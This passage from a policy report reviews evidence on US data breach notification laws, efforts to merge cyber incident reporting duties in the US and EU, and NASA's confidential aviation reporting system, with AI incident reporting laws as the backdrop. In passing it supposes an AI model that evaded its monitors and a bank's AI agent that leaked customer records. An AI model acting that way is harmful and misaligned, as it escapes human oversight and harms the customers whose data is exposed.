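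An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari discusses, linked deadlines and encryption rules to more identity theft, the opposite of Kesari's result. It used data up to 2015 and a simpler regression than Kesari's. Both studies found that notices to regulators and credit agencies were linked to less identity theft, which makes that finding more credible than the rest.

The rise in states without an exception for low-risk breaches is also relevant to AI, where lawmakers must decide how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. Kesari suggests that the exception rewards companies for looking after data, since a company that can show a breach was harmless avoids an embarrassing notice. The company must investigate to use the exception, and New Jersey requires it to keep a written record of its conclusion for five years. In some states the company must send its analysis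 to the attorney general even when it does not notify consumers, so the regulator learns of less serious breaches without more letters going to consumers.

### Little evidence of better security

Lawmakers hoped that the prospect of an embarrassing notice would make companies protect data better. Vaaler and Greenwood tested this with a database of more than 9,000 breaches and found no significant fall in the number of breaches or records exposed between 2005 and 2019. The result was the same for laws with different triggers, laws that require notice to attorneys general, and laws that let consumers sue.

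They describe this as a precise finding of no effect, but their figures are less conclusive. The standard errors imply that the laws might have cut the number of breaches by about 24% or raised it by about 21%. The change in the number of records exposed could be anywhere from a fall of about 70% to more than a fourfold increase. The effect of a moderately successful law could easily fall within these ranges.

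The study also counts only breaches that became known, so if companies disclosed a larger share of breaches, that could hide a real fall in their number. Vaaler and Greenwood tried to limit this problem by excluding breach records that came from attorneys general and by examining health breaches separately. Both checks gave the same result, but they still omit breaches that nobody disclosed.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, examined whether disclosure drives away a company's customers by studying Home Depot, a home improvement chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. Customers near a rival Lowe's store could easily shop elsewhere, so the researchers compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's with 114 that were farther away. They found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales in the weeks after the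 breach became public.

One breach at one chain is too little evidence to support Hydari and colleagues' conclusion that notification laws may be ineffective. Their data covered only debit card payments that a single bank processed. Their estimate for sales was so imprecise that sales could have fallen by about 16%, though their estimate for store visits rules out a fall of more than about 5%. A journalist, Brian Krebs, revealed the breach before the company did, so the study measures how customers react to news of a breach, not how a legal duty to disclose changes a company's behaviour. Hydari and colleagues also cite research on another retailer, which found that customers spent less through the breached sales channel, although the effect faded.

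Investors may respond more than shoppers do. In *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, Ashraf and Sunder (2023) used the fact that states adopted their laws at different times, and found that shareholder risk fell after adoption. This is consistent with companies taking more care, but changes in share prices reflect what investors believe about a company's security, which may differ from how well it protects its data.

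The clearest sign that these laws improved security involves encryption. Many laws excused companies from giving notice if thieves took only encrypted data, and some did not cover cases where the thieves also took the key. In Kesari's study, identity theft fell most in states that closed this gap. California's legislators expected the main benefit to come from more companies encrypting their data, not from more notices. Unlike a general threat of bad publicity, a rule that names a specific precaution gives engineers something to do.

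### What other companies can learn

Bisogni and Asghari found that when attorneys general publish breach notices, the wider security community learns about more breaches. Among these studies, only this result directly concerns the spread of information beyond the company, its customers and the state. It measures whether outsiders hear that a breach happened, not whether they learn the cause or fix the same weakness in their own systems.

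Thirty-six states collect breach reports, but only 21 publish them through a portal. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has still gathered more than 85,000 notices since 2005, many from state agencies. Overlapping duties help here because a breach that one state keeps confidential may appear on another state's portal. The new AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not offer this advantage, because all three exempt incident reports from public records laws.

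The main studies used different data and measured different outcomes:

| Study | Data | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | 800 half-yearly observations of 50 states, 2002–2009 | Harm to consumers | About 6% less identity theft |
| Bisogni and Asghari | 8,171 breaches and 3.9 million identity thefts, 2005–2017 | Harm; whether breaches become known | Slightly less identity theft; publication helps outsiders learn of breaches |
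| Vaaler and Greenwood | 765 yearly observations of 51 jurisdictions, 2005–2019 | Security, through known breaches; harm | No significant lasting change |
| Kesari, 2022 | Medical identity theft complaints | Harm | Significant fall in California |
| Kesari, 2024 | Identity theft reports, 2000–2020 | Harm, by provision | From 11.5% less to 4.9% more |
| Hydari and colleagues | 302 stores over 20 weeks in 2014 | Loss of customers, a possible reason to improve security | No fall detected |

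Vaaler and Greenwood cite a working paper by Nieuwesteeg that used breach data from 2005 to 2012. It found that companies gave more notices after states adopted notification laws, but that the overall rate of notification remained extremely low. The laws appear to have increased disclosure but left many breaches unreported.

### Late, vague and cautious notices

Companies can obey a notification law and still reveal little. California required notice in "the most expedient time possible" until its 30-day limit took effect in 2026. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse examined notices from 2020 to 2025 that gave both the breach date and the notice date, and found that only about 10% would have met a 30-day deadline. Some of the delay may have come before companies discovered the breaches, and a deadline could not have shortened that part.

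The notices are often hard to use. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou et al., 2019) analysed companies' letters to consumers and found many of them long, difficult to read and vague about the risk. Earlier research that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that very few letters told people which data the breach had exposed or whom to contact for help. Such a letter may satisfy the law, but customers cannot choose the right precaution if they do not know whether criminals have their password or their social security number.

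Some companies do not disclose a cyberattack until outsiders discover it. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell further after news of the withheld attacks, which suggests that companies had hidden the more serious ones. The study includes only hidden attacks that eventually became known, so it may miss those that companies hid most successfully. It also concerns disclosure to investors, and some of the attacks may not have required a notice to consumers.

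According to interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues, fear of lawsuits leads lawyers to keep forensic findings out of writing. State laws that let consumers sue may add to that fear. In Kesari's study, the right to sue was linked to only a 3.4% fall in identity theft, and the effect weakened over time. If the same right leads companies to avoid written findings, it may harm learning more than it helps consumers. No study has measured both effects together, however, and companies would still face negligence claims in states whose notification laws do not mention lawsuits.

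This helps explain how companies can send more notices without others learning from them. Consumers need to know what data the thieves took and how to respond, while engineers at other companies need to know how the intruders got in and which defence failed. Lawyers are most reluctant to put those technical details in writing. A state could require companies to report them too, but companies would write more freely if plaintiffs could not use the technical account in court.

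### Do people stop acting on notices?

Many people do nothing when they receive a breach notice. After the ChoicePoint breach, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the company's offer of free credit monitoring. An FTC survey found that 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notices. In another survey, 77% of respondents said they were concerned about losing personal information, but only 47% had accepted free or subsidised monitoring. Kesari puts the usual take-up of such services at 9% to 30%.

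These figures, most of which Romanosky and colleagues collected, do not prove reporting fatigue, because a one-time survey cannot show that attention has fallen. People may ignore even a first letter because it confuses them, because they think identity theft is unlikely, or because they expect the bank to cover any loss. To test for fatigue, researchers would need to follow the same people and see whether they respond less to a fifth notice than to a first.

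There is some indirect evidence that people stop paying attention to breach letters. Romanosky and colleagues found that identity theft had fallen by about 3% one year after a law took effect, but found no significant effect at six or eighteen months. They suggest that publicity briefly made consumers more careful and that people then began to ignore the letters. Kesari's finding that identity theft rose where companies had to report even low-risk breaches fits this explanation. But neither study measured attention, and Kesari prefers the explanation that exceptions for low-risk breaches encourage better security.

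Even if consumers grow tired of notices, having 51 laws is probably not the cause. A person usually lives in one state and receives one letter about a breach, however many states the company has to notify. The number of letters depends on how often companies lose data and how minor a breach can be and still require notice. Overlapping laws burden the company's staff, who must work out which laws apply, and possibly officials in several states who read reports about the same event. None of the studies measured fatigue in either group.

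Kesari also suggests enrolling breach victims in identity theft protection automatically and letting them opt out, so that a notice can reduce harm even for people who ignore it. AI regulators cannot copy this directly, because a report about a model that evaded its monitors is useful only if someone reads and understands it.

### One law or fifty

Most of these studies examine what happens when a state adopts its first breach notification law. The question for AI companies is what happens when they already have to report to one authority and must then report to several others under different rules. We can learn little about the value of additional laws from evidence that a first one works.

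Vaaler and Greenwood suggest that inconsistent standards may explain why they found no fall in breaches. They did not test this directly, but another of their checks provides weak evidence against it. Smaller companies are more likely to have customers in only a few states, so if conflicting laws were the problem, breaches at these companies should be more likely to fall after each new law. When the researchers excluded companies in the S&P 500 index of large listed firms, they still found no significant fall. The evidence is weak because many companies outside the index operate nationally and the estimates were again imprecise.

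Romanosky and colleagues also tested whether a state's law had a smaller effect when more of the other states already had one, as would be expected if national companies had changed their practices after the first few laws. They found no significant difference. They also found that stricter laws, with broader coverage, a lower threshold for notification and a right to sue, did no better than weaker ones. These results offer little support for the idea that more demanding duties automatically bring larger benefits, though they don't show that the extra laws were harmful.

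Kesari's results on extra recipients are more encouraging, but those recipients usually receive notice under the same state law, with a shared definition of a breach. The results support sending one account to several bodies that can each use it, but they do not show that a company should have to apply several definitions and meet several deadlines. The AI incident laws in California, New York and Illinois are closer to the arrangement Kesari studied, because their definitions are almost identical. The older laws that would apply to an AI failure at a bank are much less consistent.

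Vaaler and Greenwood want a single national system, with an expert body to set technical standards and publish breach data in a form the public can use. Kesari would instead have federal law set a minimum and leave states free to go further. A federal law that only repeated the basic duty to notify would add nothing, since every state already has it, and one that overrode state laws could remove the provisions that seem to work best. The two studies reach different conclusions partly because one measures breaches and the other identity theft. State laws seem to have modestly reduced identity theft but not the number of breaches.

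Lawmakers have also learned things from the differences among states that they could not have learned from a uniform law. Kesari could compare deadlines, recipients and exceptions only because some states had them and others did not. State AI laws have converged so quickly that researchers will have few differences to study, apart from California's longer deadline and the second recipient in Illinois.

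A better test of overlapping duties would compare companies instead of states. Researchers could count how many state laws applied to each breach, then measure how long the company took to give notice after discovery and whether the notice explained the cause. If overlap produces late and defensive reports, breaches that affect people in forty states should lead to slower and vaguer notices than breaches of similar size and complexity that affect people in two states. Researchers could begin with the notices that 21 states already publish.

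## Efforts to merge duplicate cyber incident reports

The US federal government and the EU have both tried to reduce the number of reports a company must write after a cyberattack, though every US state still has its own breach notification law. Officials call this harmonization, which means aligning the definitions, deadlines and forms of different reporting duties. The main American plan dates from 2022 and the main European one from 2025, but neither was in operation in November 2026.

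### Forty-five federal requirements

In 2022, Congress created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council, which brings together leaders from 33 federal agencies, according to HealthITSecurity. Congress also asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report on overlap among federal cyber reporting rules. Its inventory, published in September 2023, listed 45 reporting requirements in effect across 22 agencies, with seven more expected (IT Brew, *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds*, 2023).

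The number 45 is a poor measure of the burden on any one company, because a bank and a nuclear plant report to different agencies. The inventory counted reporting as duplicative only when the same company had to report the same incident to more than one federal agency, as the law firm Wiley explains in *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Electricity and water companies are among those that face duplicative reporting. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by AMPYX CYBER, a consultancy that works with utilities, describes how one attack on a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

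The definitions differ in how much harm they require. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) lists thresholds such as a "serious impact", a "substantial loss" and a "disruption", and notes that some rules require only the possibility of harm. A company subject to two rules with different thresholds has to analyse the same attack twice, and may have to report it to one agency but not the other.

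DHS proposed a model definition to replace this variety. An attack would be reportable if it caused any of the following, or could reasonably do so while the company was still investigating:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system;
- a serious disruption to the company's business or services;
- unauthorised access to the personal information of a significant number of people;
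- possible disruption to other critical infrastructure.

DHS proposed giving companies 72 hours to report, starting when they reasonably believed that a reportable cyber incident had occurred. New York and Illinois later gave frontier AI developers the same 72 hours and a similar starting point. DHS also proposed a common form, a single web portal, and a way for companies to add information later. It asked Congress to remove legal barriers to harmonizing reporting rules, pay for agencies to share data, and exempt the reports from public records requests, according to Paubox's *DHS publishes recommendations on reporting cyber incidents*.

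The proposals did not bind other agencies, and adoption has been partial. In January 2025, the Coast Guard adopted the model definition almost word for word for ships and ports, but it told them to report to its own response centre "without delay" rather than within 72 hours. The January 2025 draft of a rule for federal contractors that handle sensitive data allowed eight hours, but *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes a nearly final version that allows 72, as the model does. The DHS report may not be the reason for this change, because defence contractors already had a 72-hour deadline.

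Agencies have found it harder to exchange reports than to agree on common wording. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a 2024 review by Congress's audit office (GAO), DHS named harmonizing the requirements and exchanging reports efficiently among agencies as continuing challenges. If agencies adopt the same definition but do not exchange reports, companies still have to file with each of them.

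### The rule for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which created the council, was meant to reduce duplicate reporting, but it also ordered a new reporting duty. Companies in sectors such as energy, water, health care and finance would have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and any ransom payments within 24 hours.

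Congress tried to limit duplicate reporting with an exception, a form of deemed compliance. A company can skip the report to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. The exception applies only after CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement and set up a way to pass reports between them.

Some existing reports might not qualify for the exception even with an agreement. Federal banking regulators require notice of a serious disruption within 36 hours, a shorter deadline than CIRCIA's, but they do not prescribe what the notice must contain. A bank could meet that duty with a short email or phone call that omits most of what CISA wants to know. To use the exception, the bank would have to write a fuller report for its banking regulator, so it would avoid a second filing but still do most of the work.

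CIRCIA also addresses the fear that a frank report will become evidence. A report to CISA is exempt from public records requests, does not waive legal privilege, and cannot be used as evidence in court. A company that responds only after CISA issues a subpoena loses these protections. Of these protections, California's SB 53 offers AI developers only the exemption from public records law.

These protections, however, conflict with the aim of merging reports. Other regulators generally may not use information obtained solely from a CIRCIA report to take action against the company. That limit does not apply if a regulator allows companies to meet its reporting requirement by filing with CISA. A company might therefore prefer to file a detailed report with CISA and a cautious one with its regulator, because a single report would give the regulator more information it could use in an enforcement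 case.

CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 would have covered about 316,000 organisations. The agency expected them to file about 210,000 reports over 11 years, which included the time spent preparing the rule. It estimated that the rule would cost industry $1.4bn and the federal government $1.2bn over that period. Industry's cost is about $6,700 per report, though this also covers the time companies would spend learning the rule and preserving records.

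Many commenters wanted the CIRCIA rule to cover fewer organisations, require less work and fit better with other federal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. The target then slipped to May 2026, and officials began to rethink the rule after the backlash (The Record, *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*). A gap in funding for CISA's parent department delayed further public meetings until June, and CISA aimed to finish the rule in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026).

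The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting it around existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Congress passed the law more than four and a half years earlier, but until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies must report to CISA, and private companies may do so voluntarily.

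### Telling investors

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has instead required most listed companies to disclose a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The filing must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. A company may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response.

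A filing can therefore satisfy the rule without explaining how the intruders got in. Many early filings were also vague about the financial effect. Companies filed under Item 1.05, the new heading for material incidents, while stating that they had found no material effect or had not yet decided whether there was one.

In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC division that oversees company filings, asked companies to reserve Item 1.05 for incidents they had judged material. They could disclose other incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01, a general heading for "other events". He wanted to keep investors from mistaking a precautionary notice for a serious loss, without discouraging voluntary disclosure. Counts of Item 1.05 filings therefore no longer include most voluntary disclosures.

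Companies can be fined for vague disclosures if regulators later learn what they knew. In October 2024, the SEC fined four technology companies a total of about $7m for misleading statements about intrusions linked to the SolarWinds hack. One, Unisys, had described its cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew that intruders had stolen its data. The SEC brought these cases under older rules against misleading investors, so they don't show that the four-day rule produces better filings.

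Critics also argue that early publication helps attackers. In November 2023, a ransomware gang reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack, although the four-day rule had not yet taken effect. A congressional resolution to overturn the rule did not become law. In May 2025, five banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal the requirement, arguing that public disclosure during an attack conflicts with confidential reporting meant to protect critical infrastructure.

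That conflict limits what any merger can achieve. CISA needs technical details quickly and can keep them confidential, while investors need a public account of what the attack may cost. If a company wrote one report for both, it would either publish details that help criminals or leave CISA without the facts it needs to warn others.

### How three European laws came to cover one attack

The EU passed its main reporting laws for different reasons. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, protects people whose personal data companies hold. NIS2 protects essential services in 18 sectors, from energy to health care. DORA, which has applied since January 2025, protects the financial system from technical failures. A ransomware attack can steal personal data and stop a service at once, so it may concern several authorities.

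The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives the example of a financial institution that also sells security services to other companies. If an attack exposed personal data, the institution could have to report it under DORA, NIS2, the GDPR and a law on the physical and operational resilience of critical services. DORA normally replaces NIS2 for financial firms, but NIS2 can still apply to the institution's security services. If the attack spread to subsidiaries in several countries, each subsidiary might have to report to its own national authorities.

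The reports cover much of the same information, such as what happened, what caused it, how serious it was and what the company has done about it. But the terms and criteria differ. The EU has a detailed template for DORA reports, while the GDPR lists what a report must contain but provides no common form. A security team may therefore have to rewrite the same facts for each authority.

### Are there too many data breach notices?

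Under the GDPR, a company must tell its data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must tell customers only if the risk to them is high, so companies must report many breaches to the authority that they need not mention to customers.

European authorities received an average of 363 breach notices a day in the year to January 2025, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper cited by the European Commission. The Commission attributes the volume partly to the low threshold for reporting. Businesses have complained about having to report low-risk breaches, but neither the volume nor the complaints show how many notices were unnecessary.

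More direct evidence comes from the UK, which was still in the EU when the GDPR took effect. In September 2018, James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at the country's data protection authority, said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. After talking to staff, roughly a third of callers decided that their breach did not meet the threshold for reporting. But the law was only four months old, and some companies may have called just to ask how it worked.

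Differences among countries suggest that some may report too little. Between May 2018 and January 2025, Dutch authorities received 171,140 notices, German authorities 167,454, and Italian authorities 11,096. That is about 950 notices per 100,000 people in the Netherlands, 200 in Germany, and 19 in Italy. Dutch companies are unlikely to have lost personal data fifty times as often as Italian ones.

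Dutch companies had been under a national notification law since 2016, so they may have been more used to reporting. Italian companies may have missed or hidden more breaches, or the two countries may have interpreted "risk" differently, even though the same European threshold applied in both. A higher threshold could spare Dutch officials many minor notices, but it would not reveal any breaches that Italian companies did not report.

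In November 2025, the Commission proposed requiring companies to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, so that officials could concentrate on serious cases. It also wants a common template and a common list of high-risk situations. But companies would have to judge the risk themselves, often before they knew exactly what the intruders had taken, and the authority would have fewer chances to notice their mistakes.

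The proposal would also extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours (European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). This would give companies an extra day to investigate but make European deadlines less alike, since NIS2 requires a fuller notice within 72 hours. A company subject to both laws would still have to write its account by then.

### The dispute over a European portal

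The same proposal, known as the Digital Omnibus, included a single entry point, a portal that would send each report to every authority entitled to it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the portal. Companies could use one submission to help satisfy the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and several other laws.

The portal would not change who receives reports or what each law requires. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that postponed the high-risk AI rules, and the portal's original list of laws did not include the AI Act. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, calls for the AI Act to be added, along with a single template and aligned deadlines. It argues that the current timetable forces companies to file updates too early.

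Tim Hickman of the law firm White & Case (2026) expects the portal to have limited effect, because a single incident may still require reports outside it. He also warns that regulators in different countries could bring parallel cases over the same facts. A company that knows its report will go to several regulators at once may write more cautiously, even if filing it takes less time.

In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*. They argued that reporting should stay with the national response teams that help victims during an attack. These teams have spent years earning companies' trust, and the governments feared that a distant portal would weaken it. They also pointed out that most organisations operate in only one country or a few, and would have to learn a new system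 for little benefit.

Another objection was that a portal holding reports from 27 countries would be a security risk, because it would show attackers weaknesses across Europe and an outage could stop companies from reporting. The Commission answered that the portal would only pass reports on and would not process the data in them. But the plan would also let companies retrieve their earlier reports, which suggests that a copy would have to remain accessible somewhere. The Commission also promised to test the portal before launch. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes a pilot phase and alternative channels in case the portal failed.

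The six governments had an interest in keeping control of reporting, but they also proposed an alternative. They wanted to map existing duties first, then align deadlines and templates, and finally harmonise definitions and agree on a common set of data. Meanwhile, a website run by ENISA would direct companies to the right national authority. This would save no time for companies that already knew where to report, though it would help the others.

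National portals could be a compromise, though few countries have them. CENTR, an association of national internet domain registries, supported them and complained during the negotiations that some governments were settling for information points instead. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the proposal from its agenda in June after a group led by Germany asked for more time (AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

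On 21 October, the Council agreed to replace the European portal with a national entry point in each country and an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). It also supported provisions for a more harmonised system and for incidents that cross borders. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position, so negotiations could not begin. The existing duties remain in force in the meantime.

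National portals would help a company that must report one attack under three laws in the same country. A company that must report an attack to three countries might still have to use three portals, unless the cross-border provisions require the portals to exchange reports.

### A common form for financial firms

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has tried to standardise the content of reports without creating a portal. In April 2025, it published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), which sets out common fields for describing a technical failure or cyberattack, its causes and its effects. FIRE separates initial, intermediate and final reports, so a company can send what it knows early and add the rest later.

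Regulators decide whether to adopt FIRE and how much of it to use, and each keeps its own reporting threshold and deadline. A bank that operates in ten countries could still have ten different reporting duties, but its staff would have fewer forms to learn, and regulators could more easily compare or combine the reports they receive.

FIRE's common format may do more for learning than a single portal would. If every regulator records causes in the same way, an analyst can find that the same faulty software disrupted banks in five countries, a pattern that might be missed in five written accounts that use different terms. But a standard field for the cause is useful only if companies fill it in honestly, and FIRE gives them no new legal protection for doing so.

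### What duplicate reporting costs

Evidence on the burden comes from official estimates, which depend heavily on assumptions, and from surveys of businesses, which have a reason to complain.

| Source | Kind of evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Official estimate | CIRCIA would cost industry $1.4bn over 11 years |
| European Commission, 2025 | Official estimate | Reporting an incident costs €440 in staff time |
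| The Commission's panel of small and medium-sized companies, 2025 | Survey by officials | €500–€35,000 per incident, including related costs |
| European Cyber Security Organisation, 2024 | Survey by a public-private partnership | 82% of organisations must notify more than one authority; 21% must notify five |

The Commission based its estimate of €440 on 12 hours of staff time at €36.50 an hour. The estimate leaves out lawyers and software, which may explain why companies on the panel gave higher figures. Reliable figures are lacking despite years of complaints about the burden. When the Commission asked businesses at a meeting in October 2025 what reporting cost them, they listed kinds of expense but could not give amounts.

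Estimates of what a European portal would save vary even more. ENISA's database recorded 1,340 cybersecurity incident reports in 2024. If each cost €440 and the portal halved that, companies would save about €295,000 a year across the EU. The Commission also calculated a saving of €41.5m, using an estimate that 160,000 organisations each have an average of 1.18 incidents a year and report them all.

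The second estimate is 141 times the first because it assumes 188,800 reports rather than 1,340. This official estimate takes its incident rate from a survey by Cloudflare, a company that sells security services. Many of the incidents in the survey would be too minor to report under NIS2 or DORA. The gap therefore cannot measure how many reportable incidents companies hide, though the Commission and EU auditors agree that underreporting is a serious problem.

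At the 2024 level of reporting, the portal would cost more to run than it saved companies. ENISA would spend €6m to build it, then €560,000 a year on eight staff at about €70,000 each. At a saving of €220 per incident, companies would have to report about 2,550 incidents a year for the savings to match staff costs alone. GDPR notices, which the estimate leaves out, could easily make up the difference if some of those breaches also required reports under other laws.

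The Commission expected larger savings for governments, because one European portal would cost less than 27 national ones. It estimated that building the national portals would cost about €15m in total. The Council gave up much of that saving by choosing national portals, which keep reporting closer to national response teams.

The assumption that a portal halves the work is also doubtful, because the 12 hours include deciding which laws apply and collecting the facts, and a portal would not change the laws. In a hypothetical case, staff might spend four hours deciding which laws apply, four collecting facts and two on each of two forms. A portal that accepts one form for both laws would save two hours, or a sixth of the total. If the two laws also shared a definition, staff might save another two hours when deciding which laws apply.

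Businesses told the Commission that reporting takes up responders' time during an attack, so money may not be the best measure of the burden. Losing the only engineer who understands the system for two hours on the first night could delay a repair, whereas twelve hours of reporting spread over a month matter little. None of the official estimates includes a value for that delay.

### Merging portals, merging definitions and removing duties

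People use "harmonization" for several changes that solve different problems.

| Change | Example | What it solves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portal | The Commission's single entry point | Entering the same facts in several places | Different definitions and deadlines |
| One form | FIRE | Reports that authorities cannot compare | Deciding when to report, and to whom |
| One definition and deadline | The DHS model | Repeated legal analysis | Events that fall outside the shared definition |
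| One report counts for two duties | CIRCIA's exception | Writing a second report | Agencies must agree to share |
| Fewer duties | A higher GDPR threshold | Too many minor reports | Authorities learn less about minor breaches |

With a portal, the German subsidiary of the earlier hypothetical bank, whose AI agent leaked customer records and stopped payments, could send one set of facts to the financial and data protection authorities. Its lawyers would still have to apply DORA and the GDPR separately, and DORA's four-hour deadline would still come first. A shared definition and deadline would let them make one decision. A higher GDPR threshold would probably make no difference, because a leak of 120,000 customers' bank records is likely to put those customers at high risk.

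None of these changes would help with the bank's other failure, six months of wrongly delayed payments, because no law clearly required the bank to report it. Merging the reporting duties might even make such gaps harder to close, because every authority would have to agree before any could widen the shared definition. Under a worldwide definition copied from California's, for example, OpenAI might have had no reason to notify EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in.

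Merging definitions is therefore most useful where authorities want to know about the same event for the same reason. Two cybersecurity agencies probably do not need different definitions of a serious outage. A data protection authority and a financial regulator have different concerns, but they could still share a form and a list of basic facts, with separate questions for each authority.

### Has a merger improved any reports?

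No study has shown that merging cyber reporting duties produced earlier, fuller or more candid reports. CIRCIA's exception has never operated, and the European portal is only a proposal. FIRE offers little evidence so far because it is new and regulators have made such different choices about it. The case for all three rests on estimates of time saved and on what businesses expect.

Businesses want simpler reporting. In a 2025 consultation, companies and business associations rated the effectiveness of a European platform for all the relevant laws at 4.62 out of 6, a national platform at 4.78, and a European platform for NIS2 alone at 4.30. These results support covering several laws but show no clear preference for a European platform over national ones. They measure how useful companies expect a portal to be for compliance, not how much authorities or other companies would learn from the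 reports.

The European Commission expects simpler reporting to encourage more of it, since ENISA has found that complexity and lack of awareness are among the perceived causes of underreporting. This is plausible for a small company that does not know which authority to contact, but less so for one that stays silent because it fears a lawsuit. In the first section's illustration, disclosure cost the company $2m, so saving €220 in staff time would not change its decision.

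CISA has meanwhile tried to improve reports by asking better questions. In a new voluntary form, released on 9 November 2026, it asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. The form uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, to describe the attackers' actions. Mascellino reports that CISA says this will help it recognise when apparently separate incidents belong to the same campaign. The change did not require merging any reporting duties, and CISA has not yet published results.

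The Council's plan could provide a better test if it becomes law. National portals would probably open at different times, so researchers could compare countries before and after their portals open, much as they did with American breach laws. They would need to measure how soon reports arrive, how many identify a cause, and how often companies update them with later findings.

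## Confidential reporting in aviation

Governments hope to save companies work by merging cyber reports, but aviation authorities have concentrated on people's fear of losing their licence or being prosecuted if they file a report. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA rather than to the regulator. In 2001, Denmark made such reports compulsory while protecting the people who file them.

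### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 miles away. The crew believed the clearance allowed them to descend straight to 1,800 feet, although the minimum altitude for that stretch was 3,400 feet. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

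Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to their company's new internal safety programme, and United warned its own pilots. According to NASA (2026), no system existed for passing such a warning to pilots at other airlines.

Accounts differ on what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, knew about the near miss. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, United spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles control tower but decided it didn't need to contact the agency itself. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the FAA did receive notice. Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting system, gave a similar account in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), and said the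 FAA had not known what to do with the information.

Crash investigators found that the FAA had already known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terminology. The agency might therefore have learned little new from legally required reports. Nobody had told TWA's pilots about the danger, and the FAA had not fixed the confusing language.

### Why the reports go to NASA

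The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975 and offered to waive some penalties for people who used it. Connell said the programme received no reports in six months. The FAA could suspend the licences of the pilots it was asking to confess, and their union, the Air Line Pilots Association, told the agency that it could not be the recipient of the reports.

NASA, which studied human error in flying and had no power to punish anyone, agreed to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, the ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the alerts.

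The contrast is good evidence that it matters who receives the reports, but other things changed too. Connell credits a senior FAA official with insisting on strong immunity for reporters. Unions, airlines and other aviation groups also helped design and oversee the new system, and encouraged their members to use it. The FAA still pays for most of the system, so NASA depends on the regulator's budget even though it is independent of its enforcement staff.

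### What happens to a report

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of a busy area of airspace. He thought he had permission to enter and flew into the edge of it. Nobody was hurt, but he had broken a rule, and another pilot could easily mishear the same words. He reported the incident to NASA.

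NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) set out what happens to such a report:

1. The pilot fills in a form online or on paper. Anyone who wants protection from penalties must send it within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned of it or should have.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They look for urgent hazards and for crimes or accidents, which the system does not protect.
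3. An analyst may telephone the pilot to ask what happened and why.
4. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name and returns it as proof of filing. It keeps no copy. Analysts also delete the names of other people, companies and aircraft, and NASA eventually destroys the original report.
5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
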